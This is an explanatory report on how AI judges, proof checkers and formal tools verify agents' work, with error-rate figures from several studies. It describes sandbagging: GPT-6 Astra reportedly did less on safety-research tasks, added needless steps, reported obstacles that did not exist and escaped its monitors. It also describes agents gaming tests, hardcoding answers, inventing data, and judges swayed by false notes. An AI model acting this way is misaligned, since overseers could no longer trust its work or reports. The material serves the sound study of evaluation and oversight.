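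For proofs, the main defence is to run several checkers, and the number available has grown quickly. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, listed 36 checkers in late November 2026, some of them variants of the same program. It runs each on 97 invalid proofs, and people who find new bugs can contribute more proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. Nine checkers accepted at least one, and the worst accepted six. A team that picks two checkers at random could therefore pick a weak one.

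Checkers that share code may also share a bug. In July, lean4lean, a checker written in Lean itself, had the same fault as the official kernel, while nanoda did not. lean4lean had the fault because its developer had carried that part over from the kernel.

Proving the checker itself sound removes much of the remaining risk. The soundness proof for Breitner's con-leche covers every possible input, including a false proof that an agent has searched for a million times, so its algorithm could not contain a missing check like the one in July. The proof still relies on assumptions about set theory and the compiler. In the Arena, con-leche accepted none of the invalid proofs, but it gave no verdict on three of them and on six of the 150 valid ones. This caution is sensible when someone may be trying to get a false proof accepted, because a refusal causes delay, while a false acceptance can undermine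 every later proof that relies on it. Both con-leche and the repaired kernel accepted the Riemann hypothesis proof.

Even with a perfect checker, an agent that writes its own specification can still choose one that is easy to satisfy.

Repairing a check quickly is useful only if people install the repair and recheck the work they had already accepted. With a proof checker, they can run the corrected version on every stored proof and learn which ones depended on the bug. Likewise, once the shop adds a discounted order to its software tests, it can run them on every refund function it has accepted. Both kinds of recheck take little besides computing time.

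### Optimising against an AI judge

An AI judge is subject to the same selection, so the many attempts in the earlier example would also make it less reliable. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can learn to avoid the penalty when developers penalise whatever a judge flags during training. The model either does the task properly or cheats in ways the judge doesn't notice. A judge that works well at the start of training may therefore miss the cheating that remains at the end, and the falling number of violations it flags will look like success.

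Hu and colleagues propose an alternative to penalising flagged behaviour. They direct what the model learns from flagged runs into a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. This prevented cheating in their experiments, including some cheating that the monitor could not detect, but they tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

Asking the agent to judge itself is not a dependable substitute. In the earlier study by Zhao and colleagues, a version of the agent checked its own progress for reward hacking whenever its visible score improved. The rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics routines but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of scheduling and packing problems.

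When a direct check fails, people can usually find out why. Gopinathan reduced the Collatz disproof to a few lines, which pointed to one missing check in the kernel. The kernel's developers added the check, and anyone could confirm that the short proof no longer passed. Suppose instead that an AI judge approves the list-price refund because the agent's comments describe it persuasively. A programmer can't fix the judge by correcting one line. The shop can tell the judge to ignore comments, but this may change its verdicts on other work, and the shop can only find out by measuring the judge's error rates again. A slightly different comment might also still succeed.

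AI judges can detect things nobody thought to test for, which gives them one advantage against an agent that has been working to pass tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by writing the expected answers into their code or editing the test files. It compared an AI judge, held-out tests and a program that detects edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little.

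The faults here were different from those in *SpecBench*, where held-out tests revealed a lot, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Anyone who reads the code can spot a list of expected answers, and a judge would probably have noticed that the 2,900-line "compiler" had no code for compiling. But a judge that only read the code could easily have approved a database whose features work separately and fail together, because that code looks normal.

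## How accurate AI judges are on agents' work

Researchers measure how often an AI judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with more reliable ones on the same work. This gives a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate, but many studies publish neither. Instead, they report how often the judge agreed with humans, or what share of the results it accepted were right. Both figures depend on how good the agents were as well as on the judge.

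### Judges and fixed rules on the same web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), an early large comparison, covered 1,302 trajectories from agents that use websites. The agents ran on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their tasks came from five benchmarks, ranging from online shopping to updating schedules in office software. Six experts who did research on web agents read the screenshots, actions and agents' reasoning. For each run, they recorded whether the agent achieved its goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating the same actions.

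The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 AI judges and the benchmarks' own rules, which are direct checks such as matching the agent's answer against an expected one. They mainly measured *precision*, the share of accepted runs that had succeeded. No judge reached 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted were failures. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of failed runs that a judge accepts, can be much lower.

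The published success rates and precision figures are enough to calculate both error rates for three of the benchmarks. The table shows these rates for the judge with the highest overall precision, which ran on GPT-4o and read a text description of the final web page.

| Benchmark | Runs that succeeded | Check | Precision | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 38% | AI judge | 70% | 24% | 11% |
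| | | Fixed rules | 79% | 9% | 46% |
| VisualWebArena | 29% | AI judge | 63% | 20% | 14% |
| | | Fixed rules | 85% | 4% | 42% |
| WorkArena++ | 15% | AI judge | 63% | 6% | 44% |
| | | Fixed rules | 83% | 1% | 62% |

The judge had the same precision on VisualWebArena and WorkArena++, although it accepted 20% of failed runs on VisualWebArena and only 6% on WorkArena++. So few runs succeeded on WorkArena++ that even a small share of the failures made up a large part of the runs the judge accepted.

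On all three benchmarks, the rules passed far fewer failed runs than the judge did, but they rejected between two fifths and three fifths of the successful ones. One task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. When an agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the name by itself. Benchmarks that rely on such rules therefore understate agents' success, while the AI judge usually overstated it. The rules and the judge also both ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena and WorkArena++, although the experts rated GPT-4o higher.

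No judge did best on every kind of task. A judge built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest precision on AssistantBench, a set of open-web questions, where 87.5% of the runs it accepted had succeeded. An older design had 100% precision on WorkArena, a set of simple office tasks, but only about 56% on VisualWebArena. Another older design, NNetNav, had 77% on WorkArena and 21% on AssistantBench. WorkArena has only 18 tasks and AssistantBench only 33, so a few runs could account for some of these differences. The rules' precision varied just as much, from 100% on WorkArena to 25% on AssistantBench.

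Many of the judges' mistakes came from believing the agent. In one run, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had found the right one. A judge without the screenshot agreed. Another user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge described it as purchased.

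Giving a judge more information did not reliably prevent such errors. A judge running on the smaller GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with only a screenshot and a slightly lower 62.1% when it also had the text description.

### Why agreement can hide false acceptances

On WebArena, the AI judge agreed with the experts on 81% of runs and the rules agreed on 77%. By that measure the judge was the better check, even though it accepted more than twice as many failed runs. In the earlier notation, with *p* for the share of results that are correct, *r* for the false rejection rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate,

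agreement = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)

As agents improve, a judge's false acceptance rate has less effect on its overall agreement rate, because fewer of the results it sees are wrong. Suppose 95% of the refund functions that reach a judge are correct. If the judge rejects 1% of the correct ones and accepts 60% of the wrong ones, it will agree with a perfect reviewer 96% of the time, about one percentage point more than a judge that approves everything.

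Cohen's kappa is about 0.48 for the first of these judges and 0 for the second, which is no better than chance. Kappa is a better indicator of a poor judge than the raw percentage, but it still doesn't show whether the judge is too lenient or too strict.

Measuring *f* separately also requires more wrong results than most samples contain. If the shop has experts review 100 functions and they find five wrong, it has only those five from which to estimate *f*. If the judge accepted three of them, the 95% confidence interval for *f* runs from about 15% to 95%. Testing the judge on functions with known faults would narrow the interval much faster than reviewing more ordinary work, provided those faults resemble the ones agents make.

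### What had improved by 2026

Two 2026 judges described earlier, the exploring judge in *VeriCUA* and the rubric-based judge in *MKA*, had false acceptance rates of 7% to 8%, well below GPT-4o's rates on WebArena and VisualWebArena. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the tasks differ, both judges had more help than the GPT-4o judge, and the *MKA* rate is for single criteria instead of whole runs.

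Judges that have to give one verdict on a whole run still make many mistakes. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four such judges (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) on about 980 runs. The runs included web research, file organisation, database work, command-line tasks and fixes to open-source software. Each judge could read the full trajectory and use tools, for example to run code, query the database or fetch web pages. It judged each run three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judges' verdicts matched the benchmarks' direct checks on 70.5% to 76.3% of runs.

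No judge was the most accurate on every type of task. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate overall and was right on 83% of the file tasks, but it was right on only 63% of the command-line tasks, compared with 83% for GPT-OSS-120B. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 74% and GPT-OSS-120B on 55%.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be caused by flawed tests, since about half of the runs came from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers found many faults. Most of those runs had passed, so a judge could score well on them by approving nearly everything. The accuracy figures do not separate wrong approvals from wrong rejections. They also do not cover the strongest models of late 2026, which may judge better.

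### How a misleading note changes the verdict

In everyday use, a judge often receives someone else's opinion along with the work, such as a comment from an earlier reviewer or a cheaper model's note that the run probably failed. Brown and colleagues asked whether a judge that can inspect the evidence will resist a wrong opinion.

The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict on a run. They then added one sentence to its instructions and had it judge the same run three more times. According to that sentence, an expert had already reviewed the run and was confident of the opposite verdict. If the judge had passed the run, the expert had supposedly found unmet requirements, and if it had failed the run, the expert had supposedly found that the agent met them all. The sentence included no evidence. The researchers counted how many of the judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

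| Judge | Accuracy without a note | Correct verdicts overturned | Accuracy if notes contradict only correct verdicts | Accuracy if notes contradict every verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 47.0% | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 66.8% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 54.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 50.5% | 62.8% |

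Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge without a note but the least accurate when the notes were always misleading. A team that chose its judge by accuracy on clean tasks would therefore have picked the one most easily swayed by a false opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 looks the most robust, but part of its advantage may come from favouring its own work, since it had produced the runs on two of the five datasets. On one of them, SWE-bench Verified, it changed only 10 of 393 correct verdicts.

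The last column is higher because some notes were right. When a judge's first answer was wrong, the note contradicting it pointed to the correct answer, and the judge sometimes switched to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 81 such corrections and 78 new errors.

False notes caused both kinds of mistake, but usually more false rejections than false approvals. On the database tasks, a note that the agent had failed overturned 61% of correct approvals, while a note that it had succeeded overturned 34% of correct rejections. The difference was larger for web research, at 53% against 14%. The pattern reversed only on SWE-bench Verified, at 21% against 36%. Brown and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The models may have seen this popular benchmark during training, and the trajectories there already contained passing tests, which may be hard to dismiss. This exception matters most to a team fixing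 software, because a false assurance can get bad code accepted.

The wording of the note also mattered. In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked which of seven or nine kinds of error appeared in a failed run. The researchers then measured what share of the kinds it had left unmarked it would mark because of a note. The share averaged 80% when the note was attributed to a domain expert and 38% when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge. The word "definitely" had nearly three times the effect of "possibly". Telling the judge that the errors were present produced a share of 46% to 65%, compared with 22% to 24% for asking it to check for them. Anyone who wants a second opinion from a judge should therefore ask it a question and leave the first reviewer's conclusion out of the prompt.

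Judges abandoned some correct verdicts even when the note's writer admitted to having only skimmed the run and thought the agent might not have finished. Averaged over judges and datasets, this note overturned about 11% of correct verdicts, compared with 31% for the confident expert's note.

#### Whether the judges had looked

The two Claude models usually investigated before wrongly following the note, so instructions requiring a judge to investigate would not be enough to fix this. In one case, an agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted the new rows, confirmed that all 200 were there with the right values, and then failed the run because the expert had supposedly found a failure.

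Brown and colleagues had three AI models compare each overturned verdict with the judge's original run and classify what went wrong. They attributed 75% of Claude Opus's errors and 67% of Claude Sonnet's to this kind of deference. In other cases, the judge invented a reason to agree with the note. One judge found nine files sorted correctly by size, then decided that the agent must have been working in a backup folder and that the real check would look elsewhere. The remaining cases involved a shallower search. In one, an agent was supposed to analyse a company's records of about 300,000 employees but instead made its own tables with 12 invented rows. Without a note, the judge counted the rows in the real tables and caught the deception. When it was told in a note that the work was complete, the judge never queried those tables and scored the work 95 out of 100.

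The Claude judges overturned more correct verdicts in runs where they had taken more steps, whereas the two open-weight models overturned fewer. These correlations are weak, and the study did not control the number of steps. Difficult cases could both take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt, so the result doesn't show that investigating makes a judge more gullible. Still, it makes longer investigation an unpromising remedy by itself.

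#### What instructions to verify achieved

The researchers tried four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6. False notes overturned 18% of its correct verdicts when there was no remedy, and true notes corrected 30% of its wrong ones.

| Remedy | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| Warning not to rely on earlier reviews | 5% | 12% |
| Requirement to list the criteria and cite evidence for each | 16% | 19% |
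| Guidance on verifying claims, drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass to overturn failures that cite no specific fault | 16% | 29% |

Making the judge cite evidence barely helped, as one would expect if it had usually found the evidence already. The one-line warning worked much better because it addressed the deference directly, and the guidance on verification came second. Both remedies were written by people who knew what kind of note the judge would get, so they would probably work less well against influence that nobody had foreseen.

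Brown and colleagues object that the warning also removes useful corrections, and they want judges that count an earlier opinion only when their own investigation supports it. Such judges would be better if they were available. About a third of the corrections did come from a new check. In one case, a web page that would have exposed a false claim was blocked. Without a note, the judge treated the claim as plausible, but after a note that the run had failed, it found an archived copy that showed the claim was wrong.

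Still, the simple warning looks worth having. Suppose a judge is right on 75 of 100 runs and then sees a note contradicting each verdict. At the rates in the table, it would be right on about 69 without the warning and 74 with it. If it saw no notes, it would stay at 75. A careful human reviewer's notes would be right much more often than these artificial ones, so the shop might want to use them, but it could compare them with the judge's verdict afterwards.

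### Poor work that looks normal

A direct check had already established the answer for those runs, so it was possible to detect a wrong verdict. Monitoring is harder when an agent does less than it could and the shortfall looks like ordinary failure.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had been doing this on some research tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the company built pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code. Only the variable and function names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like research on making AI safe and the other like research on making it more capable. Scored against a hidden rubric, the model completed about 10% of the work in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference.

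OpenAI's staff had first noticed the problem in their own work. One researcher made no progress on a project for days until switching to another model. In the passages of OpenAI's report quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the staff describe a model that added unnecessary preparatory steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of the sessions they noticed, the monitors had not flagged any misbehaviour, and the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less.

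Each of these actions also occurs in honest work. Programmers abandon solutions that seem to work and ask for more preparation than a task turns out to need. A monitor that looks for signs of bad intent will therefore find little to flag in such a session. A monitor that looks for poor work would need an estimate of how much the model should complete. If a model normally completes 16% of a task's rubric, completing 10% seems unremarkable, and the gap shows up only in a comparison of many matched tasks.

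The finding doesn't give the monitors' false acceptance rate. Staff noticed the sessions because something had gone wrong, so they are not a random sample, and OpenAI had set its monitors to look for misbehaviour, not low quality. The finding is still good evidence that a clean result from such a monitor reveals little about whether the work was competent. The report also describes a grader used in the model's training that was supposed to catch reduced effort. In one test, it scored quietly reduced effort higher than either an open refusal or a complete job.

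A run's final answer can be misleading. Wang and colleagues searched the raw logs of 58 failed runs by one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. A judge reading only that answer would have no reason to suspect this, but a simple text search of the log found it. Something raised an alarm in 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined in detail, but no response removed the error.

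A monitor can also fail by raising so many false alarms that reviewers stop reading them. Lù and colleagues asked their judges to flag side effects, and about 7% of the flags from the GPT-4o mini judge were correct. That judge's results imply that about 72 of the 1,106 test runs (6.5%) had side effects, so flagging runs at random would have been right nearly as often.

#### What an absence of alarms is worth

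Suppose 20 of every 100 results are poor and a monitor wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. If it catches 80% of the poor ones, about 5% of the results it leaves unflagged are poor. If it catches only 10%, about 19% of the unflagged results are poor, barely better than the 20% with no monitor. Both monitors leave most results unflagged, and nobody can tell them apart without knowing what share of the poor results each one catches.

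Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, raised this difficulty about a much larger body of evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing unintended goals. They thought the conclusion was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it assesses the company's argument and doesn't measure any monitor's error rate. The same doubt about detection applies to a shop whose judge has approved every refund function for a month. Those approvals are reassuring only if the judge has also rejected functions that the shop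 knew to be faulty.

### When people disagree about the right answer

Researchers can count an AI judge's errors by comparing its verdicts with the results of a direct check, if the task allows one. For other tasks, they compare the verdicts with people's opinions, so some of the judge's apparent errors are actually mistakes by those people.

Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one agent's WebArena runs, and the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. If both were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, each was wrong about 5.7% of the time, because the chance that exactly one of them is wrong is

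2 × 0.057 × (1 − 0.057) ≈ 0.107

A perfect judge would then agree with either expert only about 94% of the time. It would also seem to have a false acceptance rate of roughly 3% on WebArena, because it would accept runs that an expert had wrongly marked as failures. The GPT-4o judge's rate was 24%, so mistaken labels explain little of it.

They matter much more where experts disagree more often. In GDPval, the experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, so even a good judge can hardly score far above that. A judge's score can also be too high. If both the experts and the judge prefer a confident, well-formatted fund memo to a correct one, they will agree and both be wrong. More reviewers would reduce the random disagreement but not the shared preference.

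#### Whether accuracy carries over

It would be convenient if a judge's error rates on checkable tasks, where the answers are known, also held on judged tasks. To test this properly, researchers would have to measure both of one judge's error rates on checkable tasks and see whether they predict its error rates on judged tasks where careful experts had settled the answers. Neither Lù and colleagues nor Brown and colleagues ran that test, but some of their results bear on the question.

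A judge's accuracy on one task often doesn't carry over to another, even when both tasks are checkable. GPT-OSS-120B was right on 83% of command-line tasks and 55% of database tasks, although it could use tools on both. Accuracy can also differ between questions about the same run. The GPT-4o mini judge was somewhat useful for deciding whether a web agent had succeeded (about six in ten of its approvals were right), but almost useless for deciding whether the agent had caused side effects.

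Judges may also make different kinds of errors on open questions. Brown and colleagues extended their experiment to questions such as how robust a piece of code was. They had no direct check for these, so they could measure only how far a judge moved from its own first verdict. On whether the task had succeeded, the judges invented evidence in 33% of the harmful changes. On robustness and on how the code behaved when run, they did so in 11% to 19% and more often just deferred to the note. When there is no fact such as a row count to contradict, a judge can agree with the note by weighing the same facts differently. AI models made these classifications, which is a reason for caution, but the results suggest that a remedy tested on checkable tasks might not work on tasks that require judgement.

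Scores on checkable tasks are still useful for ruling out judges. If a judge accepts a quarter of failed web tasks, where the evidence is on the screen, there is little reason to trust it on the fund memo. A judge that does well on checkable tasks has shown that it can find and use decisive evidence, but the memo may require it to decide how much several true facts matter to the client. To learn how well it does that, the investment firm would have to test the judge on memos that two or more of the firm's experts had already assessed independently, including some they agreed were bad.

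## Whether judged tasks can be made checkable

The investment firm could avoid some of that testing by leaving the judge less to decide. Wei pointed out that preparation can make work easier to check, and several research groups are trying to turn questions of opinion into questions a program can answer. Suppose the shop asks an agent for a market report on whether to start selling second-hand coats. A program can add up the sales figures and confirm that the quotations are real, but it can't determine whether the advice is good.

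### Preparing the check before the work begins

To write an answer key, somebody has to know the right answer. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) avoids this requirement by showing a model a good response and a worse one in random order and asking which is better. A program can mark the choice because the position of the better response is already known. RLVR means training a model on answers that a program can mark. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) instead turns tasks such as summarising into a game with a hidden value. The software sets that value, so it can mark any guess exactly.

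Both methods are useful for training because they can produce as many exact marks as needed, but neither can mark the shop's report. The multiple-choice question depends on an earlier judgement about which response is better, and a correct guess in the game is only indirect evidence of a good summary.

The shop can also set its acceptance criteria before the agent starts. For example, it might decide to sell second-hand coats only if the expected profit margin is at least 15% and the opening stock costs no more than €30,000. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a model write the criteria from the request alone, without seeing the agent's work. The agent then can't narrow the goal to something it has already achieved, such as "the provided tests pass".

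An engineer at Anthropic had two agents negotiate the criteria for a video game maker. Before writing any code, a coding agent proposed what it would build and how to test it, and an evaluator agent reviewed the proposal. They agreed on 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The resulting program could run a game, whereas in the program built by a single agent, the characters ignored the player's input. But the full system cost over 20 times as much and included a planning agent and repeated testing, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agreed criteria contributed.

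*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) comes closer to isolating their effect. Agents did ten small programming tasks, sometimes from an ordinary request and sometimes from a contract that listed the goal, the permitted files, the acceptance criteria and the evidence to hand over. All 64 runs passed the hidden tests, so the contract could not have raised the pass rate. Reviewers rated the evidence from runs with a contract higher in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lower in none. Agents explained which files they had changed and why in 93% of runs with a contract and 7% without one. The contract increased token use by 13%. The reviewers were AI models from the same family as the agents, so human reviewers might value the extra evidence differently.

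A third approach is to split the task. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", which means splitting a task repeatedly until each part fits an available check, such as a proof or a unit test. This is a proposal without an experiment behind it. It also works only if the parts add up to the whole. If c is the claim that the work is right and φ₁ to φₙ are the conditions that a program can check, the split has to satisfy

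φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ ⇒ c

In words, if all the conditions hold, the work must be right. In the system built by Sun and colleagues, a model tests each split by looking for two kinds of counterexample. In the first, every condition holds but the claim is false, which would reveal a missing condition. In the second, the claim is true but a condition fails, which would mean the condition is too strict.

This search soon runs out of cases for a refund of the right amount, but it may never run out for the coats. Even if the market is growing, the stock is affordable and the nearest competitor is far away, the shop could still lose money because its customers stop buying new coats. Adding a condition about new coats would leave other ways to lose money.

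### Asking for evidence along with the answer

An agent can make its work easier to check by showing where each claim comes from. In the system described in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the software rejects any claim that doesn't point to an exact place in the source material. A program then checks the claim if it can. Otherwise, a separate model reads the claim beside its source, without seeing the conversation that produced it. The model may accept a paraphrase, but not a fact or a causal explanation that the source doesn't support.

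Sun and colleagues go further and produce a certificate for the whole piece of work. It lists the requirements, the check for each one and its result. Models propose and run the checks and review the evidence, but ordinary software calculates the verdict. A check that crashes never counts as a pass, and if a requirement can't be checked in the available environment, the work can get at most a "partial" verdict.

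The certificates were tested on command-line tasks by using them to choose the best of five recorded runs. The choice mattered on 36 tasks, where some runs had succeeded and others had failed. Using the certificates led to a successful run on 30 of these, compared with 24 when the same model was used to score the runs. However, a task counted as a success if a successful run ranked first, even if it tied with failed ones. Certificates have only a few possible verdicts, so they probably tie more often than numerical scores do, and part of the advantage may come from this rule.

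### FormalJudge

Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, divide the work differently. A model answers small factual questions about what the agent did, and a solver, a program that tests logical formulas, combines the answers into a verdict. They explain the method with a user who asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel stay from 15 March. FormalJudge checks this in four steps:

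1. A model breaks the request down into the facts that matter: whether there is a flight, the total cost, the budget, the arrival date and the check-in date.
2. The system finds these facts in the trajectory. Ordinary software reads structured data such as prices and dates, and a model answers the remaining questions, seeing only the part of the record that each one needs.
3. A model writes the requirements in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs. Here they are "total cost ≤ budget" and "if there is a flight, check-in date ≥ arrival date".
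4. The solver, Z3, tests the facts against the requirements. The cost passes, since 750 ≤ 800, but 15 March is earlier than 16 March, so the booking fails.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three sets of tasks. Agent-SafetyBench tests for unsafe actions, and VitaBench covers requests such as food deliveries and travel bookings. In Deceivers, some of the agent's tools are broken, and the tasks test whether the agent reports this or invents a result. Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge in every method. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over the seven models used as agents.

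| Task set | Plain AI judge | Judge with a structured record | Judge that writes Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60 | 65 | 66 | 76 |
| VitaBench | 66 | 67 | 70 | 75 |
| Deceivers | 65 | 74 | 75 | 94 |

On average, letting the judge write Python helped more than asking it to reason step by step or showing it examples. FormalJudge did best with every agent on every task set. On Deceivers, it was right more than 90% of the time, even when a 7-billion-parameter model judged a 72-billion-parameter agent.

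These results have two weaknesses. On Agent-SafetyBench and VitaBench, the "correct" verdicts came from leading AI models, including Claude Opus 4.5 itself, so the figures show agreement with other AI judges. On Deceivers, the researchers knew which tools they had broken, which is much better evidence. But they counted a run with broken tools as deceptive if the agent gave a substantial answer without disclosing the problem, and FormalJudge's main formula for detecting deception is

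tool error ∧ substantial answer ∧ ¬disclosed

The formula nearly repeats the definition of the right answer, whereas the plain judge was only asked whether the agent was honest or deceptive, so much of the gain may come from a clearer question. Each formula contains facts about a single run, so it hardly matters here that a proof covers all possible inputs, which is why Zhou and colleagues consider the solver better than Python. A line of Python would combine the same three facts correctly. A fairer test of the solver would give both methods the same facts and formulas.

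### Lean4Agent

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan before the run and its trajectory afterwards. The plan is a written workflow that says what each step reads, does and produces. Lean first checks the structure, for example that each step reads only values that earlier steps have produced. A model then writes down what must be true before and after each step, and Lean checks that the earlier steps establish whatever the later ones need. In one plan for fixing software, Lean found before the agent started that a step meant to verify the repair had no access to the evidence it needed from the previous step.

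This part of the proof rests on an assumption called *LLMExec*, which is that a model can complete a step whenever the step's starting conditions hold. After the run, the system tests whether the model actually did so, and it divides the conditions among three methods:

| Method | Conditions it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | Those with an exact definition that Lean can decide | The output has the required data format |
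| An outside Python program | Those that depend on something beyond Lean | A web address works |
| An AI judge | Those that exist only as a description in English | The agent has found the underlying cause of a bug |

In one run, the agent treated a repair as verified although some tests were still failing. The system traced the failure to the verification step, a model rewrote the instructions for that step, and the next attempt succeeded.

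To measure the value of checking plans, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 40 plans. For each of two benchmarks, they compared three plans that passed the checks with three that failed. Averaged over five models, agents following the approved plans solved 58% of 50 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 43% for the rejected plans. On 100 multiple-choice questions about AI research papers, the figures were 37% and 28%. Three plans on each side is a small sample, and the approved plans tended to have clearer instructions and better rules for retrying. Even with an approved plan, agents failed on 42% of the software problems, so checking plans is useful for choosing one but can't replace checking the result.

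### Mistakes behind a formal verdict

In both systems, a model writes the conditions, and an error in them can produce a wrong verdict that looks like a proof. The Paris example contains such an error. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the day of arrival, but the formula only requires check-in to be no earlier than arrival. A booking starting on 20 March, four days after the flight lands, would satisfy the formula, so the solver would correctly accept it even though the user would have nowhere to stay for the first four nights.

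Errors in the facts have the same effect. FormalJudge has a model answer 15 yes-or-no questions about each run in Deceivers. If the model answers each correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 15 right in about 74% of runs (0.98¹⁵). Not every wrong answer changes the verdict, but the solver can't detect which answers are wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that most of the remaining mistakes arose when a model broke down the request or read the trajectory.

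Wang and colleagues examined all 1,460 conditions in the 12 plans they had tested and found 36 that were wrong. Nearly all were too permissive, but correcting the errors didn't change whether any plan passed. This is encouraging, although 12 plans are too few to show how often such errors would matter elsewhere.

Developers of similar systems acknowledge what their checks leave out. *StatClaim* (2026) issues Lean certificates for statistical claims, but users must still trust that the definitions have the right statistical meaning and that the code correctly translates a study's description into a theorem. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) proposes a formal language for scientific arguments and warns that its checker does not establish that the claims are true, that the evidence is accurate or that the formal version matches the original prose.

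A formal verdict is still easier to dispute than a judge's general impression. The user can read the formula for the hotel, notice the "≥" and ask for "=". This only works if the system shows the formula and the extracted facts along with the verdict, and somebody reads them.

### A market report, requirement by requirement

Suppose the agent reports that people in the shop's region spend €40 million a year on second-hand coats: €22 million online, €13 million in charity shops and €5 million elsewhere. It adds that the total was €32 million two years ago, quotes a trade association, and recommends that the shop start selling second-hand coats in spring. In the table, "judged" means that a person or an AI can reach a reasonable verdict from today's evidence, and "unsettled" means that the evidence isn't enough to reach one.

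| Requirement | What would settle it | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The quotation appears on the cited page | A text search | Checked |
| The three amounts add up to €40 million, and the growth is 25% | A recalculation | Checked |
| The opening stock costs no more than €30,000 | The suppliers' price lists | Checked |
| The €22 million on the cited page is for coats, not for all clothes | Reading the page | Judged |
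| The report covers the competitors that matter | Knowledge of the local trade | Judged |
| The recommendation follows from the evidence | Weighing the evidence against the shop's aims | Judged |
| Sales of second-hand coats will grow by 10% next year | Next year's sales | Unsettled |
| The shop will do better with second-hand coats than without them | A comparison of two futures, of which the shop will see only one | Unsettled |

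Checking an agent's arithmetic proves little if the agent invented the numbers. In one of FormalJudge's test cases, the user asked for inflation figures for the United States and China from a data file. The file was on the right topic, but its list of regions was empty. The agent returned figures for both countries in the requested format and didn't mention that the data was missing. This answer could have passed arithmetic and format checks. Requiring the agent to say where each number appears in the file, and having a program look there, would have shown that the figures were invented.

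The shop can use its 15% rule to move part of the recommendation into the "checked" rows. If the agent forecasts sales of €50,000 and costs of €41,000, the margin is 18%, and a program can confirm that the rule favours going ahead. But the result depends on the forecast. If sales were €45,000 and costs stayed the same, the margin would be about 9%, and the rule would favour staying out.

The rule therefore still requires judgement, but concentrates it on the forecast and the choice of 15%. This is an improvement because the shop's owner may know local customers well enough to dispute a sales forecast, but may not be able to assess a 30-page report. Treating the report as mostly verified because most of its rows were checked would be a mistake, since the shop's decision depends mainly on the unchecked ones.

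### Whether rubrics improve agreement

When no program can check whether a requirement is met, a rubric can still bring an AI judge's judgements closer to people's, as it did with health advice. In *iRULER* (2026), agreement between an AI judge's total essay scores and those of two experienced writing tutors was 0.88 with a rubric and 0.76 without one, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the individual criteria was lower, at 0.53 to 0.73.

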